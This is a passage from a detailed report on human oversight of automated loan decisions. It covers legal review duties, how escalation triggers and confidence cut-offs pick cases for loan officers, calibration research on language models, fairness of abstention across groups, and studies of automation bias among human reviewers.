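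But the other 225 wrongful refusals would stand. Some of these applicants might assume the computer was right, borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or not know what to dispute. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because people must also be able to identify the grounds for the decision. A freelancer whose letter mentions only "insufficient income" may think the lender dislikes irregular earnings. If the letter gives the income figure the system used, the freelancer can see that it is wrong.

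Mistaken approvals would usually go unchallenged too, at least until the borrower can't afford the repayments, and by then reversing the approval isn't enough to undo its effects.

Delay causes other harm that a successful appeal may not repair. Under California's time limits, an answer can take 90 days. The GDPR generally allows one month, with up to two more where requests are complex or numerous. A home buyer who needs the loan could lose the house well before either limit. The lender could reduce this harm by answering urgent appeals within a day or two, but none of these limits requires it to.

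### Which rules the lender would meet with appeals alone

If the lender closed its escalation queue and offered every refused applicant a proper appeal instead, the result would vary by law.

| Law | Would appeals alone be enough? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No. Someone must also monitor the system and be able to stop it. |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the contract or consent exception already applies, or a national law with suitable safeguards permits the decision. |
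| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Largely, if the lender also informs applicants about the decisions and lets them make representations. Sensitive data is subject to stricter limits. |
| California's privacy regulations | Appeals replace the opt-out, but not the risk assessment, notice or access duties. Most loan data is exempt. |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Yes for the review duty. The lender must also send notices, allow corrections and keep records for at least three years. |
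| California's SB 1120 | It does not apply to lenders. A health insurer that relied on appeals would break it. |

In the UK and Colorado, the lender could therefore close its queue without breaching the rules on human review, but applicants might be worse off. With the queue, an officer reviews the 1,000 applications on which the model is least confident. Without it, a person would review one of these applications only if the system refused it and the applicant appealed.

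## Whether the trigger sends the right cases to a person

The lender's queue protects applicants only if the decisions with the lowest confidence scores are the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong, and 300 of those errors are among the 1,000 escalated applications. Trigger recall, the share of wrong decisions that are escalated, is then 60 per cent. A random draw of 1,000 applications would contain only about 50 errors.

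Suppose also that officers, who may be hurried or inclined to trust the system, correct half of the errors they see. The number of wrong decisions left is:

500 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 350

Officers saw 150 of these and let them through, but nobody saw the other 200. Better training, better screens and more time per file therefore cannot bring the total below 200, even if officers made no mistakes on the files they saw.

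Officers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly overturn 4 per cent of the 700 escalated decisions that were correct, they create 28 new errors and the total rises to 378. The queue then reduces the original 500 errors by 122, or about a quarter.

The lender's own records would give a better impression, because they would include the 150 files in every 1,000 that officers corrected but not the 200 errors outside the queue. The escalation rate is even less informative, since a lender that escalated a random tenth of its applications would have the same rate. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on approving AI agents for business use, argues that such a rate cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to cases after escalation. The paper therefore measures the reliability of the system and its reviewers together.

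### Kinds of trigger

A confidence threshold is only one way to choose cases, and each alternative misses different errors.

| Trigger | How it selects cases | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The system's score for its own output is below a cut-off, or among the lowest | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Fixed rule | The case has a set feature, such as a large loan or a vulnerable applicant | Mistakes in ordinary cases |
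| Anomaly detector | The case is unlike the data used to train the system | Mistakes in familiar-looking cases |
| Random selection | Every case has the same chance | Most mistakes, but no particular kind |
| Model trained to defer | A model estimates whether a person would do better | Kinds of mistake missing from its training records |

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, distinguishes two reasons for declining. The first is that a case is ambiguous, meaning the available facts do not settle the outcome. Among loan applicants with a modest income and one missed payment, some will repay and others won't, and more records of the same kind may not help separate them. The second is that a case is novel, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. An applicant might earn a living through a kind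 of online platform that did not exist when the developer built the model.

A confidence score works better for flagging ambiguous cases than novel ones, since a model can produce a high score for an applicant unlike any in its training data. An anomaly detector can screen applications before they reach the model, so a lender can add one to an existing system. But a detector used this way doesn't use the model's output, so it can't detect a bad decision about an ordinary applicant.

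Fixed rules have the advantage of not depending on the system's assessment of itself. If the lender sends every refusal above €50,000 to an officer, the officer receives those cases even when the model is overconfident.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule (1970) is the standard way to set a confidence cut-off. Under this rule, the system should act alone only when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of a review. If a review costs a fraction *c* of what a mistake costs, the system's probability of being right must be above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise passes the case on. How far the probability is past the cut-off makes no difference, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action.

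Suppose a review costs the lender €30 and a wrong decision costs €300. The cut-off is 1 − 30/300, or 0.9. A decision with an 85 per cent chance of being right has an expected error cost of €45, so it is worth reviewing. At 95 per cent the expected cost is €15, and the review would cost more than it saved.

The cut-off depends heavily on whose losses the lender counts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents an escalation system for content moderation and estimates the cost of an error from the business a company would lose when dissatisfied customers left. A lender that did the same might value a wrongful refusal at the interest it failed to earn. If it also counted the harm to the applicant and put the total at €1,500, the cut-off would rise to 0.98 and many more cases would go to officers. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a cut-off based only on the lender's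 own losses would be hard to defend as commensurate with the risk.

Chow's rule also gives review a fixed cost, which assumes that officers always reach the right answer. The officers in the example correct a wrong decision half the time and spoil a correct one 4 per cent of the time. For a decision with probability *p* of being right, the average gain from review is €300 × (0.5 × (1 − *p*) − 0.04 × *p*). This exceeds the €30 cost only when *p* is below about 0.74. Weaker reviewers therefore justify fewer escalations, which supports the sceptics' doubts about extending review to every case.

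The rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that the cut-off given by Chow's formula is the only one that minimises expected cost when confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 80 per cent confidence, for example, are right 80 per cent of the time. They also show that a constant bias in confidence has the same effect as shifting the cut-off. If the lender's system overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, a cut-off of 0.9 lets through decisions with only an 80 per cent chance of being right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. They addressed this by setting different cut-offs for different classes of outcome.

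The lender's quota is less sensitive to this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were ten points too high, the same tenth of applications would still rank lowest and go to an officer. The quota fails when wrong decisions score higher than correct ones, and shifting every score by the same amount would not fix that.

### Learning to defer

A model's low confidence does not show that a person would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the system takes the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account. In the paper's example, a model is poor at recognising a type of skin cancer that lacks pigment, so an ordinary confidence trigger would send such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the patient is better off with the model's answer. The paper shows mathematically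 that using a confidence trigger is a special case of learning to defer, in which the reviewer performs equally well on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the ideal rule, which is to send a case to a person when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also explain why adding the trigger after building the model can be a mistake. Suppose officers judge self-employed applicants very well, and a simple model cannot fit both self-employed and salaried applicants. A model trained alone would compromise between the two groups and might do badly on both. If the developer trains the model and the trigger together, the model can specialise in salaried applicants and leave self-employed applicants to officers.

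Both papers report gains in accuracy, but Madras and colleagues simulated the human decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag did so in some of their tests. A real lender would need records of its officers' decisions and of the correct outcomes, but it doesn't have those outcomes for the applicants it refused.

Learning to defer also raises a fairness problem. Madras and colleagues suggest that if a reviewer is biased against a group, a less biased model should pass the reviewer fewer of that group's cases. This might produce better decisions, but the lender would withhold human review from some applicants because its own staff treated them unfairly. Correcting or replacing the reviewers would be easier to justify. The approach could also conflict with a provider's instruction to review every low-scoring application, including those that reviewers handle poorly.

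### Why errors escape the trigger

If the system misreads a monthly income of €3,400 on a payslip as €340, it can refuse the applicant with high confidence, because the confidence score reflects how clearly the recorded facts point to refusal, not whether they are true.

Poor calibration has a similar effect with a fixed cut-off, because inflated confidence scores put doubtful decisions above it. Scores that were once reliable can also become misleading when conditions change. For example, a lender might have tested its system when interest rates were low and kept the same cut-off after rates rose and more borrowers began to struggle. Gaube and colleagues note in their oversight framework that some warning signs appear only when someone looks at many cases together. A loan officer reading one file at a time would be unlikely to notice that scores had drifted.

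Bias can be the hardest cause to detect, because the model may handle a biased decision like any other. If past officers routinely refused part-time workers who could have repaid, a model trained on their decisions will refuse similar applicants with confidence. These refusals are not mistakes when judged against the training data. The loan test by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for example, counts a prediction as correct when it matches what the lender did. A trigger built to catch errors defined this way would not catch an unfair practice that the model had copied.

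Changing the cut-off addresses few of these causes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a real trigger and an ideal one into five parts: outcomes that nobody could predict, limits of the model, cases ranked in the wrong order, too little data, and changes after deployment. The aim is to identify the largest part before trying to fix it. For the lender, more data might help with an unusual occupation, while a misread payslip requires checking the document.

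The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems "will transfer control to humans when handling atypical or outlier situations". Such systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond what they can handle reliably. Even when a system registers high uncertainty, it will not stop or pass the case on unless its designers have built in a way to do so.

One example EDPS gives is Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a service for patients of the UK's National Health Service. According to EDPS, the healthcare regulator reported in 2018 that the tool had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks, and had suggested "hysteria" to a woman with a breast lump. These cases should have gone to a clinician, but the tool answered them itself. Another example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A trigger based on uncertainty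 about an obstacle cannot work if the system has not detected one.

The EDPS recommends building the conditions for handing a case to a person into the system. A welfare system, for instance, should alert an official when income records conflict with the income a person declared, or when there are signs of hardship but no documents to prove it. A rule that compares extracted income with bank deposits could catch the lender's misread payslip even if the model's confidence was 99 per cent.

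### Calibration and abstention in language models

Recent tests show how much the reliability of large language models' confidence varies. These results matter to the lender if a language model reads its documents or proposes its decisions. A conventional credit-scoring model produces its probabilities differently and would need its own test.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions that included science, logic and reading comprehension. On average, the models gave 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. One task gave the models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked them to guess the age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was close enough. In the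 hardest version, where the guess had to be within one year, the average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent.

This is a large error, but it would not necessarily make a trigger fail. A cut-off of 70 per cent would escalate a case scored at 34 per cent just as it would one scored at 10 per cent. Across all the questions, higher confidence also went with higher accuracy. The risk is greater near the cut-off, where a moderately hard case with a true probability of 60 per cent might score 75 per cent and go through without review.

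ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and averages it over all questions. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always giving 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. A lender therefore can't assume that an upgrade will leave its trigger working as before.

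The worst model's scores also fell almost entirely into two clusters, one near 25 per cent and the other between 80 and 100 per cent, so moving a cut-off from 40 to 70 per cent would hardly have changed which answers went to a person. However, these questions are very different from loan files. Some asked for a particular word in a novel or for facts that the models had no access to.

Declining to answer is a different task from giving a probability. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that included false premises, missing details and outdated information. Larger models did little better, and training models to reason step by step made them 24 per cent worse on average at abstaining. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models were much better calibrated on the lifespan task, with an average calibration error of 0.037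 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Both results can hold, because a model may give sensible odds on a well-posed question and still answer one that it should have declined. The lender's model could therefore give a sound estimate from a complete file but still make an unwarranted decision when a page is missing.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions in several domains, including whether a lender had approved a loan application, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The prompt usually indicated how accurate such a prediction was, for example by stating that 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700 had been approved. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was 53 per cent, so the model acted on predictions that were little better than chance. For two other models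 it was above 100 per cent, meaning that they would escalate more than half of their cases even if every prediction was right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

The researchers removed that information to measure the estimates of the models' own accuracy implied by their behaviour. These estimates were too high in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80 per cent against an actual 78. But its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one content moderation condition. An average over a whole product can therefore hide serious errors in one of its uses.

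Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent. Training another model to calculate the expected cost brought its share to 100 per cent, even in a domain absent from its training. But that model was applying a formula to an accuracy figure given in the prompt. Without the figure, it made up estimates and its share fell to about 84 per cent. Training can teach a model to apply the lender's cut-off, but the lender still has to supply a reliable measure of accuracy.

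Bachar and colleagues train a second, simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. The second model combines the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or an unclear policy. This reduced costs compared with existing measures of uncertainty on two moderation datasets. The flags also help determine where to send a case, since missing evidence calls for an experienced reviewer and an unclear policy needs rewriting. Asking the language model to explain its reasoning first inflated its confidence, so they excluded measures derived from that reasoning from their results.

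### Whether some groups get worse treatment

A trigger can raise overall accuracy and still do little for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that abstained when their confidence was low, on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five. The results were much less consistent for the groups on which the models had been least accurate. In a test on pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the group with the lowest accuracy, but from 77 to 95 per cent for the group with the next lowest. In a test on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the lowest group fell as the model abstained more.

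This happened because these groups had an unusually large share of confident mistakes. One of the datasets concerned fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model may learn to use the tube as a sign of the fluid and then wrongly clear patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition doctors may not have found yet. In lending, a model might similarly take a long credit history as a sign of reliability and confidently reject recent immigrants who have always paid their bills.

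When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention improved accuracy for all of them. Training a model this way requires knowing the group of each person in the training data, and a lender may not hold data on ethnicity or disability.

The gaps do not always appear. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether school pupils will answer questions correctly. The models abstained in 19 to 22 per cent of cases for each gender category. The rate differed more by age, at 15 to 18 per cent for younger year groups and 22 to 29 per cent for older ones. The paper attributes this to differences in difficulty, not to unfair treatment. Equal abstention rates are only partly reassuring, because a model can still make far more errors for one group in the cases it decides itself.

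Escalating people's cases too often can also disadvantage them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses consumer credit under UK law. Groups with little or incomplete data in past lending records are likely to receive more uncertain predictions. If uncertain cases go to manual review, these applicants wait longer and depend more on the habits of individual loan officers. The paper argues that this can count as a detriment under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. A model can also be well calibrated for applicants overall but badly calibrated for one group, so its uncertainty about that group may be wrong.

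They compare withholding an uncertain prediction from the officer with showing it beside a warning flag. They consider the flag legally safer because the officer keeps the information and the process differs less between applicants, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. Their comparison assumes a person decides every case. At the lender, a flag in the queue would not remove the larger difference between applicants whose cases go to an officer and those whose cases don't.

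Institutions can also use uncertainty as a pretext. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns that they might deliberately defer decisions about people they would rather not serve. If the lender's queue became slow enough, some escalated applicants would give up, and the lender would have turned them away without recording a refusal. The lender should therefore compare escalation rates, waiting times and withdrawals across groups, as well as errors in the decisions it didn't escalate.

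### Better triggers and what they cost

Escalating more cases is the simplest remedy, but it brings diminishing returns. Suppose the lender doubles its quota to 2,000 and the additional 1,000 applications contain 80 of the 200 unseen errors. Trigger recall rises to 76 per cent, and officers correct 40 more errors. If they still wrongly overturn 4 per cent of correct decisions, they also create about 37 new errors, so hiring four more officers yields a net improvement of about three decisions a month.

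Rules based on the stakes send reviewers the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 600 applications a month are for loans above a certain sum, and 60 of them are already in the queue. Reviewing the other 540 would take just over two more officers. If these decisions are as accurate as the rest of the unescalated ones, about 12 are wrong and officers would correct six. At the same 4 per cent rate, they would also wrongly overturn about 21 correct decisions. The rule is worthwhile only if officers rarely overturn sound decisions in clear cases, or if the errors they correct are much more harmful than those they add. Limiting the rule to refusals would reduce the workload, but wrongly reversing a refusal could still leave a borrower with a debt they can't repay.

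Checks on facts may take less effort. A rule that escalates an application when the payslip and the bank deposits disagree targets a known cause of error, and the officer knows what to look for. It also raises false alarms, for example when an applicant is paid into two accounts. An anomaly detector raises them too, because most unusual applicants are assessed correctly. Separate confidence cut-offs for different kinds of applicant can correct uneven calibration, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that setting them takes more data, which is scarcest for the groups that most need them.

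Random audits of unescalated cases correct few errors. A monthly sample of 200 would contain only four or five. If officers audited these cases in time taken from the existing queue, they would read 200 fewer doubtful files, which would contain 60 errors at the queue's average rate. The audit is still worth doing because it is the only one of these measures that can reveal kinds of error nobody anticipated, and it can later serve as evidence that the trigger works. But it needs more careful reviewers than the queue has. If officers missed half of the errors in the sample, the lender would estimate 100 unseen errors a month instead of 200 and overestimate the trigger's recall.

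## Whether reviewers notice and correct errors

The lender's figures are based on officers correcting half of the wrong decisions they see. The real share depends heavily on the kind of mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people in which reviewers corrected 82 per cent of one kind of AI error but only 31 per cent of another. Of 300 wrong decisions in the queue, officers would correct 246 at the first rate and 93 at the second.

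The participants were online workers who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's output but had set them by hand, so they knew which were wrong. People were best at spotting garbled figures, such as one with two digits confused. They spotted slightly fewer, 77 per cent, of the wrong figures that were in the table but belonged to another year or category. The 31 per cent rate was for figures that broke the task's rules on what to count, although those rules appeared on every screen.

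A payslip figure of €340 instead of €3,400 resembles the first kind of error. Treating a freelancer's one-off payment as regular income is more like the last kind, because every number on the officer's screen would match the documents, and the officer would have to work out that the model had misused a correct number.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Experts also follow wrong advice. In a 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case, but the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a reliability score and traffic-light colour from three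 other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in the summer of 2025, measured the harm from wrong advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases. Half received sound recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half received three sound recommendations and three with deliberate errors. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

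These averages probably understate the effect on a doctor who reads a wrong recommendation. They include the three cases with sound advice, and only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate. Earlier medical studies found rates of between 6 and 11 per cent. These rates count only the mistakes that the AI introduced, so they don't measure the share of the AI's errors that experts missed.

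### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

The study closest to the lender's situation is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

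About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a "fair" model that left both out. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

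These professionals often rejected the model's advice. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. An overseer can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias.

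*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring experiment in which 528 people completed 1,526 scenarios, with four minutes for each to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

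Study design may explain part of the difference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues made the competing candidates about equally qualified, so the AI's recommendation could decide the choice when the résumés did not. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and participants had stated their preferences beforehand. If so, a biased system would have the most influence on decisions about borderline applicants, and a confidence trigger sends many of those applicants to human review.

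### The mammography study and the 2024 meta-analysis

Much of the recent work builds on a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises its results. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
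|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In its briefing, the EDPS cites this study and suggests showing reviewers how confident the system is and training them in its strengths and limits. Later trials give more support to showing confidence than to training. The 72 physicians did better when they saw a reliability rating for each case, while the 44 physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after completing their training.

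A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson, Swana and colleagues, reports its finding that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance in decision tasks but improved it in tasks that involved creating something. It also reduced performance where the AI was better than people and improved it where the AI wasn't.

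This benchmark is demanding because people who are better than the AI could improve greatly on its decisions and still do worse than they would alone. If the AI is better, a loss means that adding a person made its decisions worse. The lender needs to know only whether its officers improve on the system's decisions. The meta-analysis suggests that officers are more likely to improve on them for applications the system handles badly, which supports sending those applications to a person.

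### Time and workload

The lender spends 40 minutes on each of its 1,000 escalated applications, which takes 667 hours a month and requires four officers. Ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one officer's full working time, and two minutes each would take about 33 hours, or roughly four days. A manager who wants to cut costs can therefore reduce review time by 95 per cent, from 40 minutes to two, and still keep a person "in the loop" for every escalated application.

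It is less certain how much the extra minutes improve accuracy. Half of the images in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had a time limit. The limit did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their new answers were further from the truth. Experts also relied more on the AI when their time was limited.

Beck and colleagues' participants set their own pace and spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. Time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, the slower ones missed fewer errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. Slower participants may simply be more careful people, so giving hurried staff more time might not produce the same improvement. Participants also spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, so errors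 did not generally make them look harder.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender whose loan officers decide small-business applications after seeing an AI's recommendation. As the officers became mentally tired, they added less to the profit that the AI's recommendations alone would have earned. Profit is an incomplete measure of oversight because a wrongful refusal may harm the applicant more than the lender.

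To judge whether longer reviews are worth the money, the lender would need to know how many more errors officers correct and how many more correct decisions they spoil. Suppose officers correct 20 per cent of errors at two minutes per file and 50 per cent at ten. The longer review then corrects 150 of the 300 errors instead of 60, for an extra 133 hours of work. If an officer's time costs €45 an hour, each additional correction costs about €67, well below the €300 that a wrong decision costs the lender in the earlier example. If officers also wrongly changed 28 more correct decisions in the longer review, each net improvement would cost about €97. The two detection rates are invented, and the experiments described here do not provide real ones for loan files.

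### Expertise

Experience helped in the mammography study, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts depended less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts who were more confident while using the AI depended on it more. A confident loan officer might therefore be a good judge of borrowers, or might feel sure only because the score matches their own view.

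Experience does not always help reviewers. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of differing quality. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. The lender's senior officers could therefore become less useful after a model upgrade.

According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, judges often override algorithmic advice, but only some do better than the algorithm. When researchers added facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, to a statistical model, its predictions became more accurate for the better judges and less accurate for the worse ones. The better judges may have been using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

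In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it, even though the task had objectively correct answers. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. An employer who fills a review team with the AI system's keenest supporters may be choosing the people least likely to catch its mistakes.

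### Seeing the system's answer first

A common measure of how far advice moves people is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent, sees that the system puts it at 30 per cent, and settles on 20 per cent. The officer gave the system's estimate a weight of (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean the officer ignored the estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean the officer adopted it.

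Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, and a study of AI-assisted cancer assessments in which general practitioners moved 54 per cent. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced pathologists' final answers almost as much as the pathologists' first estimates did. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is good and independent of the reviewer's own view, but if the system is badly wrong, a reviewer who moves halfway adopts half of its error.

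A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), lay participants applied a strict standard when the AI made no recommendation. When it did make one, they needed less evidence to give a positive answer, although their overall performance stayed the same. An officer who sees "refuse" at the top of a file might similarly accept weaker grounds for refusal, and this would not show up in average accuracy figures.

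Green suggests that reviewers record a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's answer, which addresses both problems. The pathologists gave their own estimates first, but two weeks earlier, so their experiment does not show what happens when an officer writes down a view and sees the score a minute later. Hiding the answer altogether would lose the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made participants much less accurate than they were without AI.

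### Explanations and warnings

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a system's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study could see how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, including gender and nationality under the generic model, but the discriminatory model still changed whom they chose.

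Explanations worked better in a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that loan evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both an explanation and extensive information about the applicant. Having both led them to rethink their decisions and reduced gender bias. The extra information may have mattered because an explanation is hard to dispute without facts to check it against, just as the officer in the payslip example would find "low income" a convincing reason for refusal before opening the payslip.

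Instructions can also help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment by Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

Warnings about particular cases seem more promising than general ones. In the JRC study, a warning about the model as a whole did not make people less likely to follow the model. The 72 physicians received a reliability rating for each recommendation, and their scores rose. But they also saw a general accuracy figure, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the individual ratings.

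### When errors are rare

Reviewers may stop looking for mistakes if they seldom find one. Dell'Acqua concluded that people can put in less effort when AI advice is very good, so a weaker AI may sometimes produce better results when paired with a person. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding of performance losses when people work with an AI that outperforms them is consistent with this, though other explanations are possible.

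A short run of good results isn't always enough to change how people judge later ones. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three correct figures at the start and others three wrong ones, but the two groups judged the next seven with no meaningful difference. Years of experience with a reliable system could have a stronger effect than three examples.

For the lender, the rarity of errors matters most in the random audit of unescalated decisions. A monthly sample contains only four or five errors, or about one for each of the four officers. Experiments in which a third or half of the advice is wrong offer little guidance on how well people would find errors this rare.

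Reviewers may not correct large errors more often than small ones, though a safeguard should. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### The cost of disagreeing

Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra step led people to reject fewer figures and miss more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not suffer. For a loan applicant, though, one effect does not make up for the other. If the system proposes a refusal and disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, the reviewer is more likely to accept the refusal.

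In that experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. Pay schemes may matter more in a permanent job. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less when their own interests diverged from the company's. Judging officers on both the quantity and the quality of the loans they approved made the additional information they gathered more valuable.

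Disagreeing can also have social consequences for reviewers. In interviews after the JRC experiment, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Only 13 people took part in these interviews, but the lender's officers also never learn whether their refusals were right.

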